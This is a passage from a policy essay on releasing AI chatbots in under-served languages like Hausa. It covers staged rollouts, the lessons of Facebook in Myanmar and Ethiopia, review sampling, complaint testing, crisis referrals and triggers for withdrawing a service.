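The developer knows the model best, but it profits from serving the language and bears little of the harm. Governments are answerable to some of the speakers, but they can abuse the power to define harm. Lucas and colleagues cite a Freedom House report finding that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove speech that those in power dislike. A government that could decide what an assistant may discuss in a minority language might start by restricting complaints about itself.

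Speakers have the best claim to decide about risks to themselves. In an essay for CEPA, Schlaepfer says that language communities should routinely help design models, and asks policymakers to invest where they would bring the most benefit to the most people. These goals can conflict, since Fongbe speakers would wait a long time if larger languages always came first.

Lucas and colleagues go further and say communities should be able to refuse to take part. For example, a community might let researchers use its language data but forbid its use in commercial products. They point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their data. That may be harder to arrange for Hausa, whose speakers live in several countries and have no single body to represent them.

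Speakers of a language shouldn't have the final say on every risk of releasing a model in it. If a model will help make a weapon when asked in Hausa, the victims could live anywhere, so Hausa speakers can't accept that risk for them. Developers and regulators should set the limits on such help for every language. Speakers are better placed to judge which local harms matter, how serious a wrong answer is, and which kinds of help they would least like to lose.

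A developer could pay a panel of perhaps a dozen Hausa speakers from Nigeria and Niger, including a nurse, a teacher, a farmer and some people who don't read English. The developer would show them real answers, good and bad, with the estimated number of each, and ask how many solved problems they would give up to prevent one harmful answer. It would publish their views and explain any decision that went against them. A dozen people can't represent every Hausa speaker, but they would know things about the choice that a team in San Francisco doesn't. They wouldn't have to agree on a number. In the worked example, someone who said 20 and someone who said 400 would both choose the restricted service.

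## Opening a language in stages and watching what happens

A developer that decides to serve Hausa with restrictions can open the service to Hausa speakers in stages and decide in advance what results it needs from each stage.

The main benefit of opening in stages is that fewer people run into a fault before the developer finds it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 ends in dangerous advice. A service that opens to everyone and handles 100,000 conversations a month would give dangerous advice about 100 times in the first month, while a pilot that stops at 3,000 conversations would give it about three times.

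### What each stage needs

A staged release plan has to settle who gets access, which features stay off, what evidence the developer needs before moving to the next stage, and who can reverse the decision. The plan below is an invented example for releasing a model in Hausa after it has passed a pre-release test.

| Stage | Who has access | What stays off | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
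| 1 | 100 paid Hausa speakers who also read English | Doses, legal advice, voice, sending messages for the user | Speakers read 300 conversations and find no severe failure |
| 2 | 3,000 volunteers, some of whom read only Hausa or can't read | Doses, legal advice, sending messages | Speakers read 3,000 conversations and find no severe failure; staff answer Hausa complaints within two days |
| 3 | Everyone | Doses, except fixed answers that a pharmacist wrote | Three months without a trigger for restriction; a nurse approves a sample of medical answers |
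| 4 | Everyone | Only what is also off in English | Monitoring continues |

At 95% confidence, passing stage 1 shows that the failure rate is at most about 1%, and passing stage 2 shows that it is at most 0.1%. The stage 2 standard is fairly strict. A model that fails severely in one conversation in 10,000 would pass it about 74% of the time, and a model that does so in one in 1,000 would pass 5% of the time.

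The best people to start with are Hausa speakers who also read English. They can compare the Hausa answer with an English one and have other places to get advice, so a mistake is less likely to hurt them. But they aren't typical users, and they will ask different questions from the mother in Sokoto. The developer should count good results from zero at each stage and not carry over the 300 from stage 1. The developer also has to add voice by stage 2, because otherwise nobody who depends on it will have tried the service before it opens to everyone.

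One named person on duty should be able to switch off a subject, or the whole language, within minutes and without asking the managers responsible for growth. Switching it back on should take two people, one of whom knows Hausa. Staff should rehearse this before launch. An open-weight model can't be switched off this way after release, so all the staging has to come first.

### How Google staged Bard and AI Mode

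Google released both Bard and AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search, in stages. Outsiders can reconstruct those stages from Google's announcements and press coverage.

| Date | Product | Who could use it | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bard | Invited people in the US and UK | English |
| May 10, 2023 | Bard | Anyone in over 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU or Canada | Japanese and Korean added |
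| July 13, 2023 | Bard | Brazil and the EU added | Over 40 |
| March 2025 | AI Mode | Paying subscribers in the US | English |
| May 2025 | AI Mode | Everyone in the US, and later the UK and India | English |
| August 2025 | AI Mode | People in over 180 countries | English |
| September 8, 2025 | AI Mode | No change | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese added |

When Google added Japanese and Korean to Bard, it promised to keep "high standards for quality and local nuances" as it expanded. Some features reached new languages later than Bard itself did. In July, Krawczyk and Subramanya announced that Bard could read its answers aloud in over 40 languages, but people could add images to a question or adjust the tone of an answer only in English.

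Bard went from three languages (English, Japanese and Korean) to more than 40 in nine weeks. The first three all have plenty of digital text, so problems in them were a poor guide to problems in Swahili, which Google added in July. Google also didn't publish its criteria for adding a language, so outsiders can't tell whether Bard could have failed a stage.

Google kept AI Mode in English for about six months. Google's *AI Mode is now available in five new languages around the world* says the company expanded it in September because its model had become much better at understanding languages and answers would be locally relevant. The post doesn't mention safety testing, though Google may still have done some. PPC Land noted that Google had set no dates for bringing restaurant and ticket booking to the five new languages. Holding back such features is sensible, whatever Google's reason, because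 a misunderstanding does more harm when it leads to a booking than when it leads to a bad paragraph.

Staging by country differs from staging by language, although announcements often mix the two. In May 2023, people in India could use Bard, but not in Hindi, while people in Paris couldn't use it even in English. Android Authority attributed the delay in the EU and Canada to apparent regulatory concerns, and Krawczyk and Subramanya said Google had consulted privacy regulators before the July expansion. French speakers in Paris were therefore probably waiting for regulatory questions to be settled, not for a safety test in French. AI Mode also reached India in English before it was available anywhere in Hindi.

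Opening a service one country at a time limits how many people a fault can affect. But once the service is open in Nigeria, people there will type Hausa into it, whatever language the launch was meant for. An outsider who reads that a company is "expanding carefully" should check whether it is adding countries gradually or languages gradually.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook's record in Myanmar shows what can happen when a service adds users much faster than it adds staff who understand them. In 2012, about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. By 2018, Facebook had 18 million users there, a third of the population, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. The growth followed the 2013 deregulation of telecommunications, when the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. For many people, Facebook was the only site they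 used.

The protections grew much more slowly. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, and that before then most reviewers of Burmese posts spoke English. People could post in Burmese, but the form for reporting a post was in English. Facebook's software had trouble reading Burmese because most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, an encoding of the script that doesn't follow the international standard. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote for Facebook that the use of Zawgyi made harmful posts harder to detect and report.

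Local organisations had raised concerns with Facebook since 2012, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy. In 2015, David Madden, an entrepreneur who had worked in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that people were using the platform to stir up hatred.

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began an operation against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. The International Court of Justice later found that the army killed about 10,000 of them. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 pages linked to the military from July to December 2017. According to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026), 36 of them published over 10,000 pieces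 of hate speech in those months. The army chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the operation began. It removed 37 for hiding who ran them and only six for human rights violations.

Investigators disagree about how much blame Facebook deserves. In September 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" and regretted that the company couldn't supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The mission left open whether posts had caused the violence and asked for an independent study of that question. BSR found that Facebook was "directly linked" to the harm through what its users did, but had not caused or contributed to it. Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) concluded that the company's algorithms had "proactively amplified" content that incited violence. The disagreement is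 largely about whether recommending a post counts as an act of the company or of its users.

By November 2018, Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, or one for every 200,000 of its roughly 20 million users there. Warofka also reported that Facebook itself had found 63% of the roughly 64,000 posts and comments it acted on as hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in late 2017. The 63% isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how much hate speech Facebook missed. It would also rise if users gave up reporting.

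Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* found that serious hate speech persists on Facebook a decade after the earlier campaigns. Researchers monitored three platforms, assessed 232 Facebook posts against international standards, and tested whether reports and appeals got them removed.

Courts have not held Meta, Facebook's parent company, liable. Two Rohingya women sued it in the United States over its algorithms, and on April 28, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, Bloomberg Law reported in *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over content that others provided. But all three judges joined opinions urging the full court to reconsider how broadly it reads that law, according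 to Part of the Appeal's *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*. One of them, Judge Berzon, would protect decisions about whether to publish a post but not decisions to recommend it, the Daily Journal reported. The women asked for a rehearing, and in June Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that Meta opposed it.

On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it has found a state responsible for that crime. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the judges treated the military's hate campaign, including its use of Facebook, as part of the evidence of genocidal intent. They rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts were themselves direct incitement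 to genocide. The court decides disputes between states, so it could not rule on Facebook's conduct.

### Facebook in Ethiopia

Facebook made a similar mistake in Ethiopia after seeing the results in Myanmar. BSR had warned in 2018 that hiring local staff for one country would raise expectations in others, and suggested choosing countries by the severity of the risk, Facebook's market share and its power to change things. But internal documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed that in 2020 Facebook had no hate-speech classifiers for Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two largest languages. Civil war broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020.

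In November 2021, gunmen shot Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home after Facebook posts named him and made accusations against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts before the killing and that Facebook responded only afterwards. He and others sued Meta in Kenya, where contractors moderated posts from Ethiopia. In April 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The ruling did not decide whether Meta is liable.

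### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A chatbot developer can easily repeat the mistakes Facebook made with staff and tools. It can gain millions of users in a language because phones got cheaper or the model improved, without anyone deciding to launch in that language. Its complaint form may be in English, and its filters may not be able to process the language's script. People who know the country may warn the company for years without reaching anyone who has the authority to act.

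Facebook showed one person's post to millions of others, while a chatbot usually answers one person at a time. A bad answer about tuberculosis can't go viral by itself, although a propagandist could use a chatbot to write posts that do. So a chatbot in Hausa is much less likely than a social network to contribute to mass violence on its own, and more likely to harm people in separate incidents that nobody counts together.

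That scattered harm is harder to see because chatbot conversations are private. Activists in Myanmar could find hateful pages and show them to Facebook because the pages were public, but people outside a chatbot company can see a conversation only if a user shares it. A chatbot developer therefore needs its own monitoring even more than Facebook did.

A chatbot's developer is also more directly responsible for the content, because it trained the system that wrote the answer. BSR found that Facebook was only linked to the harm, on the grounds that users wrote the posts. Section 230 may therefore protect a chatbot's developer less, since the law covers information that another party provides, though it might or might not cover a chatbot that quotes a web page.

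Finally, a chatbot is easier to correct than Facebook was. Facebook had to find and judge each post, but a developer can change a model's answers for every user at once. A chatbot is also easier to withdraw while few people rely on it, which is a strong reason to do the checking in the early stages. By 2018, closing Facebook in Myanmar would have cut many people off from most of the internet, including the activists who complained about it. BSR quotes one of them as saying, "We are not in the delete-Facebook camp".

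### Reporting staff by language

Facebook had two Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015, which anyone could have seen if the company had been required to publish the number. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people they assign to moderating content in each official EU language, those people's qualifications, and the accuracy of automated moderation in each language.

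Regulators elsewhere could copy this for chatbots, and a developer could adopt it voluntarily. For each language, the developer would publish the number of monthly conversations, the hours that speakers spent reading them, and how often its automatic judge agreed with those speakers. Hours are a better measure than headcount because a company could list one person under four languages.

The EU rule covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which leaves out Amharic and Burmese, and even Turkish and Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak. A version for chatbots should cover every language above some level of use, such as 10,000 conversations a month. Staff numbers also don't measure how good the staff are, but they are hard to misread, and a zero means the company has no staff for that language.

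### Reading a sample of conversations

After launch, the most reliable way to find failures is for speakers of the language to read a random sample of conversations. The rarer the failure, the more conversations they need to read, by the same arithmetic as for test prompts.

| How often the failure occurs | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | One reader at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 300 | 1.5 working days |
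| Once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 working days |
| Once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 working days |

A reviewer who reads two hundred conversations a day has about two and a half minutes for each, which is enough for a question about homework but not for a long talk with someone in distress. A reviewer who notices only half of the failures needs twice as long to find the same number.

New model versions make rare failures harder to find. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, or about 50 working days. One reader would need almost a third of that time to search for failures that occur once in 1,000 conversations, and would then have to start again with the next model. Searching for failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations would take much longer than the full ten weeks.

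Reviewers can avoid most of this work by reading the conversations where failures are likely. Suppose that 2% of Hausa conversations are about medicine and that all the dangerous answers are among them. If one in 1,000 conversations overall contains a dangerous answer, then one in 20 medical conversations does. A reviewer who reads 59 of these, which takes a morning, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. A program can find most of the medical conversations by searching for drug names and symptoms.

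The developer still needs to review some conversations at random, because a targeted search finds only the problems that somebody thought of. A reviewer might do 150 of the day's 200 reviews on high-risk subjects and 50 on conversations chosen at random. The two groups need separate totals, since a failure rate from medical conversations would greatly exaggerate the rate for the whole service.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so reading their conversations intrudes on their privacy even when it makes the service safer. The intrusion may be worse in a small language, where a reader could recognise a village or a family. The developer should ask permission in Hausa, by voice for people who can't read, and let users refuse without losing the service. It should remove names and numbers before anybody reads, give each conversation to a reader from another region, and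 delete the copies after a set time. People who refuse may have the most sensitive conversations, so the sample will probably miss some of the worst failures.

Speakers of the language can write 200 questions of the kind that users ask and put them to the live service every week and before every change of model. If the answers to ten of the questions get worse after an update, the developer knows before most users do. But engineers soon get to know the questions and may fix those answers without fixing the weakness behind them, so the speakers should replace some of the questions each month.

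### Why a lack of complaints is weak evidence

A lack of complaints can be weak evidence that a model is safe in a language. Suppose a service gives 50 harmful answers in Hausa in a month. Users notice only 20% of them, because most wrong advice is fluent. They report 5% of the ones they notice, and half of those reports reach someone who can read Hausa. Each harmful answer then has a 0.5% chance (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50) of producing a report that the developer understands. The chance that the developer gets no such report all month is 0.995^50, or 78%.

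A month without complaints is therefore nearly as likely with this service as with a perfectly safe one. If the developer initially thought it was equally likely to have either service, that month should raise its confidence that it has the safe one from 50% to only 56%.

A month without complaints is more informative if users can complain easily. With a button labelled in Hausa, a way to complain by voice, and staff who read every report, perhaps 20% of the people who notice a problem would report it, and all their reports would reach the developer. The chance of receiving no complaints despite a problem would then fall to 13%, and a month without any would raise the developer's confidence from 50% to about 88%. Users would still not report the wrong answers they don't notice, so complaints can only supplement reading the model's answers.

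The developer should also test the reporting system itself. Once a week, a Hausa speaker could send ten complaints about real bad answers, without telling staff which complaints are tests, and record how many get a useful reply in Hausa within two days. If only 30% do, a lack of complaints from users is very weak evidence that the model is working well. Human Rights Myanmar, an outside group, tested Facebook in a similar way. It first watched whether hateful posts came down without being reported, then reported them and appealed.

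### Crisis referrals

When someone writes about suicide or violence at home, a safe answer usually includes somewhere to get help, and a model can easily get this part wrong in a new language. Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, Niger and several other countries, so a Nigerian helpline is no use to a woman in Niger. Even a helpline in the right country may have no Hausa speaker on duty at night.

The developer should keep a short list of services for each country and have the model choose from it, because a model that writes phone numbers from memory may invent one. Someone should call each number every month, both during the day and at night, and ask for help in Hausa. They should also ask local organisations whether a referral could put the person at risk. Referring a suicidal person to the police may do harm where attempting suicide is a crime, and a woman whose husband checks her phone may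 need somewhere to go rather than a phone number.

Some areas will have no suitable service, and there the model should say so and help the person think of someone nearby they trust, such as a relative or health worker. A developer that can't find any working referral in a country has good reason to leave features such as companionship and counselling off there.

### When to restrict or withdraw

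A trigger is a result that the developer decides in advance will lead to a particular action. The triggers below would suit a service where a Hausa reader reviews 1,000 random conversations a week and the developer accepts one severe failure in 10,000.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| One severe failure in a week's sample | Searches for similar conversations the same day |
| Two or more severe failures in a week's sample | Turns off the subjects concerned |
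| Severe failures continue in other subjects | Returns the language to the previous stage |
| A crisis number stops working | Replaces it the same day or removes it |
| No Hausa reader for five working days | Admits no new users |
| A new model does worse on the weekly questions | Keeps the old model for Hausa |
| An election approaches or ethnic violence breaks out | Adds readers and limits political persuasion |

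If the true rate is one in 10,000, a week's sample will contain at least one severe failure about 9.5% of the time, or roughly five weeks a year. That is frequent enough to keep people alert, but too frequent for a single failure to justify restricting the service. Two or more failures would appear in the same week by chance about once in four years. If the rate rose to one in 500, about 59% of weekly samples would contain two or more, so a developer that restricts the service at that threshold would have an 84% chance of doing so within two weeks.

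The triggers based on reader numbers and violence come from the Myanmar case. Facebook kept gaining users there while it had only two people reading Burmese content. A rule that stopped growth when there were too few readers would have forced the company to hire more or wait. BSR also asked Facebook to start preparing for Myanmar's 2020 election two years ahead, because hate speech and false rumours were likely to increase before it. A developer can look up election dates in every country where people speak the language.

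Withdrawal has drawbacks too, so the developer should restrict only as much as it needs to solve the problem. If the model gives wrong doses, the developer can block answers about doses and keep help with letters and farming available. When it has to close the language, it should tell users in Hausa what has stopped and why, let them keep their old conversations, and set a date, perhaps 30 days away, to decide whether to reopen. Without a date, the restriction can easily become permanent, because the company hears least from the people it affects.

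The developer should also contact people who have already received dangerous advice. If a review finds that the model told patients they could stop their tuberculosis pills early, the developer can search stored conversations for the same advice and send each of those patients a correction in Hausa, with the address of a clinic. This requires keeping conversations for a while, which conflicts with the wish to delete them quickly. Keeping medical conversations for 60 days and then deleting them would be a reasonable compromise, if users know about it. Treatment lasts six months, so a patient who gets the correction within weeks can usually still resume the pills.
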